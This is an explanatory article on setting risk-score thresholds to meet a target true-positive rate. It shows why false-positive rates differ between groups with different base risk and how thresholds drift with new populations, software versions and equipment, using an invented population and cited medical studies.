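# Decision thresholds at a fixed true-positive rate, and why false-positive rates differ between groups with different base risk

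## What do a threshold, a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate measure?

A risk score is a number given to each person that should rise with their chance of some event, such as a cancer or an unpaid loan. Hospitals, banks and courts use these scores to decide who gets a closer look. Often they set a threshold and flag everyone who scores at or above it. For example, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidance for the health service, recommended a threshold for statins in England and Wales of 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*).

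A threshold can be set low enough to catch a fixed share, say 80%, of the people the system must not miss. When risk rises with age, such a threshold wrongly flags a larger share of healthy old people than of healthy young people, and this can happen even when the score is equally reliable for both. The same is true of any other trait that divides people into groups with different risk. Whether the gap points to a defective score depends on exactly what one counts and what one divides it by.

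### The four outcomes

A person is affected if they have the event or go on to have it. An affected person who is flagged is a true positive, and an unaffected person who is flagged is a false positive. An affected person below the threshold is a false negative (a missed case), and an unaffected person below it is a true negative. Every rate in this subject is one of these counts, or a sum of them, divided by another count or sum.

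In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) apply the ADNEX model to 894 women with an ovarian tumour, 434 of whom had a malignant one. The model estimates, before surgery, the probability that a tumour is malignant. With the threshold set at 10%, 578 women were at or above it, 414 with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones. Of the 316 women below it, 20 had malignant tumours and 296 had benign ones. Four measures can be calculated from these counts.

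| Measure | Other names | Definition | Ovarian tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR) | Sensitivity, recall, detection rate | True positives ÷ all affected people | 414 ÷ 434 = 95% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | One minus specificity | False positives ÷ all unaffected people | 164 ÷ 460 = 36% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Precision | True positives ÷ all flagged people | 414 ÷ 578 = 72% |
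| Base risk | Base rate, prevalence | All affected people ÷ everybody | 434 ÷ 894 = 49% |

The TPR and the FPR are conditional on a person's true condition, which nobody knows at the time of the decision, whereas the PPV is conditional on the flag. Van Calster and colleagues therefore consider the PPV more clinically relevant, and a woman who has just been told that the model puts her at high risk would probably agree. The FPR matters to a woman whose tumour is benign, because it gives her chance of being flagged anyway.

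Both rates depend on the threshold as well as the score. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy after a raised blood test result. The score is the blood level of prostate-specific antigen divided by the volume of the prostate, rather than a probability. A threshold of 0.08 flags 489 of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer, a TPR of 98%, and 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it, an FPR of 84%. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 raises the TPR to 99.6% and the FPR to 97%, so almost all the men would still have a biopsy. Raising it to 0.15 reduces the FPR to 43%, but also reduces the TPR to 72%.

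A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis at every threshold. An uninformative score flags affected and unaffected people at the same rate, so its curve follows the diagonal. The curve of a better score bends towards the top left corner. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen affected person scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91 on the 894 women.

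### Calibration

An ROC curve depends only on the order in which the score ranks people. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the area under the curve unchanged, though no woman would then come near the 10% threshold. A score meant to be read as a probability therefore also needs to be checked for calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) say in *Calibration* that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have or develop the event. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* gives this condition as P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *r*) = *r* for every value *r* that the score can take, where *S* is the score and *Y* = 1 for an affected person.

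Two models can rank people about equally well and still flag very different numbers of them at the same threshold. In a validation study of two million patients, two British models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, had almost the same area under the curve (0.771 and 0.776). QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At a 20% threshold, QRISK2-2011 flagged 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham flagged 206.

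Comparisons between groups need a stricter requirement. A score that is too high for young people and too low for old people can still be right on average, because the errors cancel. From here on, a score is called calibrated only if the equation holds within each group, so a young person and an old person who both score 10% each have a 10% chance of being affected.

### An invented population

Real data mix several causes together, so this example uses an invented population in which the score is calibrated in every age group. The population has 30,000 people, with 10,000 in each of three age groups, and the score takes only the values 2%, 10% and 40%. Among the young people, 180 of the 9,000 who score 2% are affected, as are 90 of the 900 who score 10% and 40 of the 100 who score 40%, for a total of 310.

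| Age group | Score 2% | Score 10% | Score 40% | Affected | Base risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 310 | 3.1% |
| Middle-aged | 7,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 590 | 5.9% |
| Old | 4,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 | 1,130 | 11.3% |
| All | 20,000 | 7,900 | 2,100 | 2,030 | 6.8% |

The groups differ only in how many of their members have each score. A score of 40% means the same thing at any age, but fifteen times as many old people as young people have that score.

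A common threshold of 10%, applied to all three groups, flags the 7,900 people who score 10% and the 2,100 who score 40%, for a total of 10,000. Of these, 790 + 840 = 1,630 are affected. The threshold misses 400 affected people among the 20,000 who score below it.

| | Affected | Unaffected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 10% or 40%) | 1,630 | 8,370 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged (score 2%) | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |
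| All | 2,030 | 27,970 | 30,000 |

The TPR is 1,630 ÷ 2,030, or 80%. The FPR is 8,370 ÷ 27,970, or 30%. The PPV is 1,630 ÷ 10,000, or 16%. The base risk is 6.8%, so a flagged person is more than twice as likely to be affected as someone picked at random.

With only three score values there are few other thresholds to try, and together they give the whole ROC curve.

| Threshold | People flagged | TPR | FPR | PPV |
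|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,100 | 41% | 4.5% | 40% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 80% | 30% | 16% |
| 2% | 30,000 | 100% | 100% | 6.8% |

The area under the straight lines joining these points is about 0.80. Using this score to catch 80% of cases requires the threshold in the middle row, which produces 8,370 false positives.

### False positives within a group

All these rates are pooled over the three age groups. To see whether unaffected people fare worse in one group than in another, we need to express false positives separately for each group. People do this in several ways that are easy to confuse.

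The simplest measure of false positives is a raw count. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, published in October 2025, covers a year of live facial recognition in London, in which cameras compared passers-by with a list of wanted people. It reports ten false alerts from more than three million scanned faces, a rate of 0.0003%. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. A campaign group called that disturbing, while the police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

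Even with a much larger sample, the eight-out-of-ten figure would not show whether Black people had a higher false-positive rate, because it is a share of the errors and leaves out how many Black people who weren't on the list walked past the cameras. If half the scanned faces belonged to Black people, their rate of false alerts was four times everybody else's, but if four-fifths did, the rates were equal. The 0.0003% is a share of all scanned faces, which is close to a false-positive rate because nearly everyone who passes a camera is not wanted, but it covers all groups together.

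Another way is to divide a group's false positives by the number of its members who were flagged. The result is one minus the PPV, but researchers sometimes call it the false-positive rate too, which causes confusion. For example, in the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial of low-dose CT screening in heavy smokers and former smokers, 96.4% of positive CT scans were false positives. Su, Henderson and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Lung Cancer Screening Effects From National Lung Screening Trial*, analysed the trial's scans under a later set of criteria for a positive result, and about 91% of the positives were still false. Yet the FPR at the first screen, with unaffected people as the denominator, was 12.9%. Both figures are correct, because few of the people scanned had lung cancer, and so false positives among a modest share of the unaffected easily outnumbered the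 true positives.

The review *Circulating Biomarkers for Early Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma Detection* misread the trial's figure as a "96% false-positive rate" and concluded that the scan was "highly unspecific". A true false-positive rate of 96% would mean that almost every smoker without cancer got a positive scan, which did not happen. In *Comparative effectiveness of low-dose CT lung cancer screening*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a false-positive rate of 95.2% for a programme in the Chinese province of Zhejiang where only 5.6% of scans were positive. They state their denominator, but readers could still make the same mistake because of the label. If they had divided by the number of unaffected people, the rate could not have been much above 6%.

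The group-wise, or normalised, false-positive rate is the number of false positives in a group divided by the number of unaffected people in that group. It applies the definition of the FPR within the group, and so gives an unaffected member's chance of being wrongly flagged. Neither the raw count of false positives nor the share of flagged people who are unaffected gives this chance. The count grows with the size of the group. The share also depends on the number of true positives, so it can even be higher in the group with fewer false positives. In the invented population, the threshold produces 870 false positives among the young and 4,950 among the old, but false positives make up 87% of those flagged among the young and 82.5% among the old.

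The normalised rate leaves affected people out of both the numerator and the denominator, so one might expect it to be the same for every age, however many affected people each group contains. Medical students learn something close to this. Monaghan and colleagues ask their readers to imagine using the prostate test, at the same threshold, in a new town where 10 or 1,000 of 2,162 men have the cancer, and tell them to expect no change in either the TPR or the FPR. They add in passing that in practice some features of a study or a population can make both rates vary.

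In practice the rates do vary. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about a third of which showed a significant link between base risk and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in base risk, so the FPR rose. When Su and colleagues reweighted the lung trial to resemble the older and sicker Americans who would be eligible for screening in ordinary practice, the FPR at the first screen rose from 12.9% to 14.3%.

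Those shifts are modest and the data are messy, so the tests or the way the studies chose their patients could explain them. Neither explanation applies to the invented population. Its score is calibrated at every age and its threshold is the same for everyone, but it still flags 9% of unaffected young people and 56% of unaffected old people.

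## Why is accuracy a poor guide to the threshold?

The 10% threshold wrongly flags 8,370 people in the invented population. The usual measure for finding a threshold with fewer errors is accuracy, the share of all people who are classified correctly. It is the number of true positives plus true negatives, divided by the total population.

| Threshold | True positives | True negatives | Accuracy | TPR |
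|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flag no one) | 0 | 27,970 | 93.2% | 0% |
| 40% | 840 | 26,710 | 91.8% | 41% |
| 10% | 1,630 | 19,600 | 70.8% | 80% |
| 2% (flag everyone) | 2,030 | 0 | 6.8% | 100% |

Expected accuracy is highest when no one is flagged, although that policy misses all 2,030 affected people. Flagging a person with risk *r* is correct with probability *r*, and not flagging them is correct with probability 1 − *r*, so flagging raises expected accuracy only if *r* is above 50%. Nobody in the invented population has a risk above 40%, so every flag lowers expected accuracy.

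Many real events are rarer still. In one large bank-fraud dataset, flagging no one is about 99% accurate. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (Minus, Coley and colleagues, 2025) used records of about 3.1 million mental health patients, 0.92% of whom attempted suicide within 90 days of a visit. When a logistic regression model flagged the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, it caught 64% of the attempts and was 90.3% accurate. When it flagged only the top 1%, it caught just 25% of the attempts, but its accuracy rose to 98.5%, close to the 99.1% it would have reached by flagging nobody.

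A classifier can also use a 50% threshold that nobody chose. Standard learning algorithms are designed for accuracy, as Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, so their yes-or-no output follows the 50% rule. If one outcome is rare, C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, often prunes its tree to a single node that puts everybody in the common class.

### What each error costs

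Accuracy is a count of errors in which a missed case and a false alarm weigh the same. Suppose instead that a false positive costs C_FP and a false negative costs C_FN, in any unit. Flagging a person with risk *r* has an expected cost of (1 − *r*) × C_FP, because the flag is wrong only if the person is unaffected. Leaving them alone has an expected cost of *r* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

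*r* × C_FN ≥ (1 − *r*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*r* ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, it is 50%, which is also the threshold that maximizes accuracy. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

Both costs are differences between what happens to a person and what would have happened under the other decision. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a judge who can detain a defendant before trial. Detention has the same cost whether or not the defendant would have committed a crime, so the cost of wrongly releasing someone is the harm of the crime minus the cost of the detention that would have prevented it. The threshold is therefore the cost of detention divided by the value of preventing the crime, which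 is 50% if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention. A judge who maximised accuracy would use a 50% threshold, in effect assuming that ratio even for violent crime.

In medicine, the harm from a wrong decision depends partly on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. For a patient at 10% risk, the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect, so 10% is the lowest risk at which the drug is worth taking. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

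Costs can also differ from case to case. Elkan's example is a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one loses it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. By the formula, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least 4%. Both thresholds are below 50%, so the bank should often refuse payments that are probably legitimate.

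Corbett-Davies and Goel list other complications, such as a shortage of money or places, and decisions about one person that affect others. The formula also requires a calibrated score, since it compares the harm from errors with a person's actual risk. But it does not include base risk. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, conclude that the same threshold is best for every group if the score is calibrated in each group and each type of error does the same harm in every group.

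### False alarms per case

A threshold also implies how many false alarms the person who set it is willing to accept to catch one more case. At a threshold of *t*, that number is (1 − *t*) ÷ *t*, because among people who score exactly *t* there are that many unaffected people for every affected one. The number is 1.5 at a threshold of 40%, nine at 10% and forty-nine at 2%.

In the invented population, 7,900 people score 10%. Of these, 790 are affected and 7,110 are not, so flagging them produces nine false positives per true positive. Lowering the threshold to 2% would catch the remaining 400 cases but add 19,600 false positives, or 49 per case. These ratios count only the people added at each step. Across everyone it flags, the 10% threshold produces only about five false positives per true positive, because the people who score 40% bring down the average.

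Net benefit uses this exchange rate to put both kinds of outcome on one scale:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ everybody) − (false positives ÷ everybody) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

Vickers and colleagues compare it to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. True positives are the income, false positives are the expenditure, and the threshold sets the rate at which one converts into the other. In the invented population, with *t* at 10%, each false positive counts as a ninth of a true positive:

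1,630 ÷ 30,000 − (8,370 ÷ 30,000) × 1/9 = 0.054 − 0.031 = 0.023.

The 10% threshold therefore has the same net benefit as finding 2.3 affected people in every 100, or 700 in all, with no false alarms. Flagging no one has a net benefit of zero, and flagging everyone has one of −0.036, so the score is worth using. The whole net benefit comes from the people who score 40%. Those who score exactly 10% add 790 true positives and 7,110 false positives. Each false positive counts a ninth as much as a true positive, so the two cancel exactly, as they must for people at the threshold.

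Van Calster and colleagues report that the ovarian tumour model ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44 at the 10% threshold, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The gain is small because almost half the women had a malignant tumour, and at this threshold missing a malignant tumour counts as nine times as bad as operating unnecessarily. That makes it hard to improve much on operating on everyone.

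### Requiring a catch rate

Instead of weighting each kind of error, an organisation can require a minimum TPR, or catch rate, such as 80%. This rules out flagging no one, the worst result of maximising accuracy, because that policy has a TPR of zero. The TPR excludes the 27,970 unaffected people, who dominate the accuracy figure. Patients or a regulator can also understand a promise to catch 80% of affected people.

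A catch rate, or sensitivity, doesn't account for false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues argue that decision theory gives no basis for requiring at least 90% sensitivity on the grounds that one wants to find at least 90% of cancers. They grant that the requirement sounds reasonable, but object that it can lead to very different thresholds depending on the base risk and the specificity. In the prostate test that Monaghan and colleagues use as an example, lowering the threshold from 0.08 to 0.05 finds about eight more cancers but leads to roughly 210 more unnecessary biopsies, or about 26 per additional cancer. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. That doctor would refuse the lower threshold, though the catch rate alone would give no reason to.

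Choosing a catch rate always implies a judgment about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Of the thresholds available in the invented population, 10% is best only if a missed case is between nine and forty-nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it is less than nine times as bad, a threshold of 40% is better, and if it is more than forty-nine times as bad, flagging everyone is better. People who insist on catching 80% of cases are therefore assuming a ratio between nine and forty-nine, whether or not they have thought about it.

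Defenders of a catch rate can reply that people often disagree about how to weigh false positives against missed cases. When researchers asked clinicians from several countries what threshold they would use for ADNEX, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A clinician who uses 5% accepts 19 unnecessary operations per malignant tumour, while one who uses 40% accepts 1.5. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar disagreement over tamoxifen, a drug that some women take to prevent breast cancer. An older standard recommends it from a risk of 1.66%, while the US Preventive Services Task Force now says 3%, which lowers the accepted number of women treated unnecessarily per case from 59 to 32. A committee that could never agree on such a number might still agree that a screening programme has to find 80% of cancers.

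This is a good reason to use a catch rate to reach a decision, but it does not make the resulting threshold the best one. The committee may agree more easily because it does not see the false alarms that come with the target. The obvious remedy is to calculate, once the target is set, how many extra false alarms come with each additional case caught, and to ask the same committee whether it accepts that number.

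Models can be compared by cost even when people disagree about the costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues average each model's losses over the range of thresholds that people seriously defend. They compared four models of breast cancer risk, one of which they had tuned to a threshold of 2%. That model did worst over all possible thresholds but best between 1.66% and 3%, the only range that matters for tamoxifen. The method helps people choose a model, but they still have to choose the threshold.

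### Other measures for rare events

Accuracy is still popular. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of them, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. At the third, a health conference, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was more common than accuracy.

A common substitute for accuracy is balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the specificity, which gives only 50% to a rule that flags no one. But for a calibrated score, balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold equals the base risk. That threshold would be 6.8% in the invented population, which means accepting about fourteen false alarms to catch one more case, and 0.92% among the mental health patients, which means accepting 108. These numbers depend only on how rare the event is, not on how serious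 it is. Balanced accuracy can also be high when most flags are wrong. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for spotting early cancer in the gullet, warns that even a low false-positive rate can produce a prohibitive number of false alarms. A test with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% has a balanced accuracy of 95%, yet at a base risk of 1% about five in six of its flags are wrong.

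The F1 score, which combines the PPV and the TPR, ignores true negatives. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) reports that F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient all involve trade-offs that shift with the base risk, and that they often lead to unstable thresholds when events are rare.

Van Calster and colleagues check whether each of 32 measures is proper, meaning that, on average, no model can score better on it than one that gives the correct probabilities. Accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 50%, and F1 and balanced accuracy only at a threshold equal to the base risk. This mattered when they corrected ADNEX, which had underestimated the women's risk. The corrected probabilities were closer to the truth and the TPR at the 10% threshold rose, but accuracy and F1 got markedly worse.

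The AUC has been criticized as a measure for rare events, but much of the criticism seems undeserved. Minus and colleagues ran 2,500 simulations for each combination of sample size, event rate and type of model. The reliability of the estimated AUC depended on the number of events, and once there were about 1,000 events, the event rate made no difference. The estimates of accuracy, PPV and F1 depended on the event rate as well. Van Calster and colleagues also defend the AUC as a measure of how well a score ranks people, but note that no AUC is high enough to prove a model useful. The AUC cannot determine which threshold to use, because it summarizes performance across all of them.

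Researchers who distrust the AUC often turn to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots the PPV against the TPR. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that the AUPRC is a better measure than the AUC when events are rare. The claim often appeared without a citation, or with citations to papers that do not argue for it. They also prove that correcting a ranking mistake between two neighbouring scores raises the AUC by the same amount wherever it occurs, but raises the AUPRC more if the scores are high.

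Choosing models by the AUPRC can favour groups with a high base risk, because high scores are more common in those groups. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base risks of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly picked the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. Picking by the AUC improved the ranking in both groups, but picking by the AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base risks, but the same bias appeared where the base risks were further apart.

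## How does a target true-positive rate set the threshold, and will the rate hold?

An organisation that has decided to catch 80% of affected people can find the threshold by sorting scores:

1. Gather people with a known outcome whose records played no part in training the score.
2. Put the unaffected people aside and sort the affected ones by score, from lowest to highest.
3. Work out how many affected people the target allows the system to miss. With 100 affected people and a target of 80%, the answer is 20.
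4. Put the threshold at the next score up, in this case the 21st lowest, and flag everyone who scores at or above it.

Training records are unsuitable for setting the threshold because a model tends to give higher scores to the affected people it was trained on than to similar new people. A threshold based on these records would be too high and would miss too many affected people.

The invented population has 2,030 affected people, so a target TPR of 80% allows 406 misses. Among the affected people, the lowest 400 scores are all 2% and the next 790 are all 10%, so the threshold is the 407th lowest score, 10%. Because so many people share a score, this threshold misses 400 people instead of 406, and the TPR is 80.3% instead of 80%.

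The 27,970 unaffected people do not affect this threshold. Their FPR of 30% is the share of them who score 10% or more. If they had all scored 2%, the threshold would have been the same and the FPR would have been zero.

The same true-positive rate can therefore come with very different false-positive rates. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied a score that hundreds of American hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. At each of four health systems, they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The false-positive rate at that threshold was 4% at one system and 17% at another.

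The World Health Organization sets two minimums for a test that decides who needs further examination for tuberculosis: a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, which caps the FPR at 30%. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) evaluated two versions of CAD4TB, which scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100, on 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho. At a sensitivity of 90%, the FPR was 45% for version 6 and 35% for version 7, both above the limit. Lowering the threshold can always raise sensitivity to 90%, but meeting both minimums requires a score that better separates people with tuberculosis from those without it. An updated target, which *Bridging the analog divide* applies to another tuberculosis program, raises the minimum specificity to 80%.

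The true-positive rate also depends on who counts as affected. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on scans of 115,973 women in the British health service. It detected 91% of the cancers found by the original screening, but only 54% of all cancers that doctors found within 39 months. A target of 80% would therefore allow a higher threshold if only cancers found at screening counted, but require a much lower one if all cancers found within 39 months did.

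### Sampling error

Because the 100 affected people are only a sample, a threshold that catches 80% of them might catch 75% or 85% of affected people in general.

Let α be the permitted miss rate, here 20%, and let *t* be the score below which exactly that share of all affected people fall. Nobody knows *t*, but if the threshold is above it, the true miss rate is more than α. A threshold at the *k*-th lowest score in a sample of *n* affected people is above *t* if at most *k* − 1 of them score below *t*. Each of them does so with probability α, so

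P(true miss rate > α) = P(Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *k* − 1).

The right-hand side is the chance of getting at most *k* − 1 heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The formula is exact if no two people have the same score, and gives an upper limit if some do. For 100 affected people and a permitted miss rate of 20%, it gives these results:

| Threshold | Misses in the sample | TPR in the sample | Chance that the true TPR is below 80% |
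|---|---|---|---|
| 21st lowest score | 20 | 80% | 56% |
| 17th lowest score | 16 | 84% | 19% |
| 14th lowest score | 13 | 87% | 4.7% |

A threshold at the 21st lowest score catches 80% of the affected people in the sample, but more often than not it will catch less than 80% of those in the population. To be 95% sure of catching at least 80% of them, one has to use the 14th lowest score, which misses only 13 people in the sample.

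*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) describes this method. It is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose theory of hypothesis testing caps one kind of error and minimizes the other. Tong and colleagues train a model on all of the unaffected people and half of the affected ones, score the remaining affected people, and choose the highest threshold that keeps the chance of the true-positive rate falling below its target within a set tolerance. The guarantee does not depend on how the scores are distributed or on the type of model. *HNPclassifier* (2026) extends the method to several ordered classes, such as grades of a disease.

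In one simulation, Tong and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets and tried to keep the rate of the more serious error below 5%. Setting the threshold so that the error rate in each sample was 5% worked only about half the time. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better. Their own method worked at least 95% of the time, as intended.

The safety margin produces more false positives. With the 14th lowest of 100 scores as the threshold, the true TPR is about 86% on average. If the scores of affected and unaffected people follow bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.80, raising the TPR from 80% to 86% raises the FPR from about 36% to about 46%. The margin could raise the FPR far more in the invented population, because the only threshold below 10% flags everybody.

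A larger sample reduces the margin. With 1,000 affected people, the method permits 178 misses, close to the 200 that an 80% target allows. With fewer than 14 affected people, even a threshold at their lowest score cannot give 95% confidence of catching 80% of future cases. Raising the target to 95%, at the same confidence level, raises the minimum sample to 59 affected people.

These minimums count only affected people, who are often scarce. Minus and colleagues found that the reliability of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of events, while the reliability of a specificity estimate depends on the number of non-events. At the rate of suicide attempts in their data, finding 100 affected people takes records of about 11,000 patients. Tong and colleagues also analysed 6,365 records from a project that forecasts mass killings by governments, and only 60 of those records preceded a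 killing. If half of the 60 are used to set the threshold, the formula allows two misses among those 30 for forecasters to be 90% sure of catching 80%. The best of three models could reach that target if forecasters accepted an FPR of up to about 40%.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023) report in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* that several loan companies already use the Neyman–Pearson approach. They argue that a bank can justify a cap on the share of defaulters it approves more easily than an exact cost for each type of error. They also add a limit on differences between groups.

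### A change in the population

The guarantee covers only new people from the same population as the sample. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) tested a similar guarantee on software that outlines organs in CT scans, where the miss rate is the share of an organ that the outline leaves out. On scans from the same source, every organ stayed within its limit in at least 95% of the test splits. On scans from another source, with a limit of 10%, only five of twelve organs did. Two of those five did because the threshold was so low that the software marked everything.

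The true-positive rate can change even if the score works as well as before. Suppose a hospital serving the invented population keeps the 10% threshold but stops seeing one of the age groups.

| Population | Base risk | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 6.8% | 80% | 30% |
| Without the young | 8.6% | 87% | 41% |
| Without the old | 4.5% | 64% | 18% |

Without the young group, the threshold catches 1,500 of 1,720 affected people (87%) and wrongly flags 7,500 of 18,280 unaffected people. Without the old group, it catches 580 of 900 affected people (64%). The score is still calibrated at every age, but the threshold misses 58% of affected young people, most of whom score 2%, and only 7% of affected old people. The overall TPR therefore depends on what share of affected people are young.

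Whether the hospital should then reset the threshold depends on why it chose 10%. If it promised to catch 80% of cases and now sees only young and middle-aged people, it has to lower the threshold. If it chose 10% because a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it has no reason to change it, since a person who scores 10% still has a 10% risk.

### A change in the score

If the score changes so that the same number no longer means the same risk, the old threshold is wrong by either standard. Software updates show this most clearly, because researchers can run both versions on the same people. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,708 people from a tuberculosis screening programme in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom tested positive. At a threshold of 0.217, the older version had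 a sensitivity of 90.4% and an FPR of 54%, while the newer version had a sensitivity of 96.4% and an FPR of 77%. The newer version found 17 more cases but also produced 553 more false positives, or about 33 per extra case.

The newer version ranked people slightly better, with an AUC of 0.78 instead of 0.76, but it gave almost everyone higher scores. Raising the threshold to 0.480 brought the sensitivity back to 90.4% and the FPR down to 57%. For CAD4TB, by contrast, Nzimande and colleagues found that the threshold for 90% sensitivity fell from 52 in version 6 to 21 in version 7, so a clinic that installed the update and kept the old threshold would have missed more cases than intended.

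Equipment can have the same effect. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied a commercial program to 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine in one Swiss screening programme. They chose a single threshold to maximise balanced accuracy rather than to meet a target TPR. At that threshold, the program caught 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% on the Philips machine. The Philips figure rests on only 35 cancers, but the median score among all women scanned on that machine was 3, compared with 10 and 8 on the other two, so the shortfall is unlikely to be chance alone. A lower threshold for the Philips machine raised its TPR to 77%.

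A new hospital usually has both different patients and different equipment. In the sepsis study, the threshold that detected 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, even though each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis more easily when it begins before admission than when it develops in hospital.

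Some research models have lost much of their sensitivity when used on data from a new source. In *ORDER-DR*, which concerns eye damage from diabetes, a threshold meant to catch at least 95% of patients who needed referral caught 94% in test images from the original dataset but 43% in another. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a model whose sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 0.8% at a new hospital. Its AUC there was still above 0.82, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores and did not reflect this drop. At other thresholds, sensitivity rose. Another model's sensitivity for scarring of the lungs, for example, went from 20% to 45%.

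However, a threshold can miss its target by chance alone. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) set thresholds to catch 95% of tuberculosis cases in one collection of X-rays, then applied them to four other sets of images. Across four models, the TPR reached 95% in only four of the sixteen trials. But the thresholds had no safety margin, and such thresholds fall short about half the time even if nothing changes. Nine of the twelve shortfalls were smaller than five percentage points. Two of the four successes are also less impressive, because they came from one model that flagged about 96% of the people without tuberculosis.

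A threshold can also go out of date while it is in use. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography system at 12 London sites, without affecting anyone's care, using a threshold based on scans from 2016. The system ranked the scans as well as it had before, but it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team adopted a stricter threshold, and the shares flagged by the system fell to 6.7% and 10%, respectively.

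The London team could react quickly because it could count the flags immediately, but a fall in the TPR is much harder to notice. The trial covered 9,266 women, but screening found only 73 cancers among them, so a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would have meant about seven more missed cancers in the whole trial. Programmes also tend to test only the people they flag, and then a missed case isn't counted until someone diagnoses it by another route.

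### Resetting the threshold

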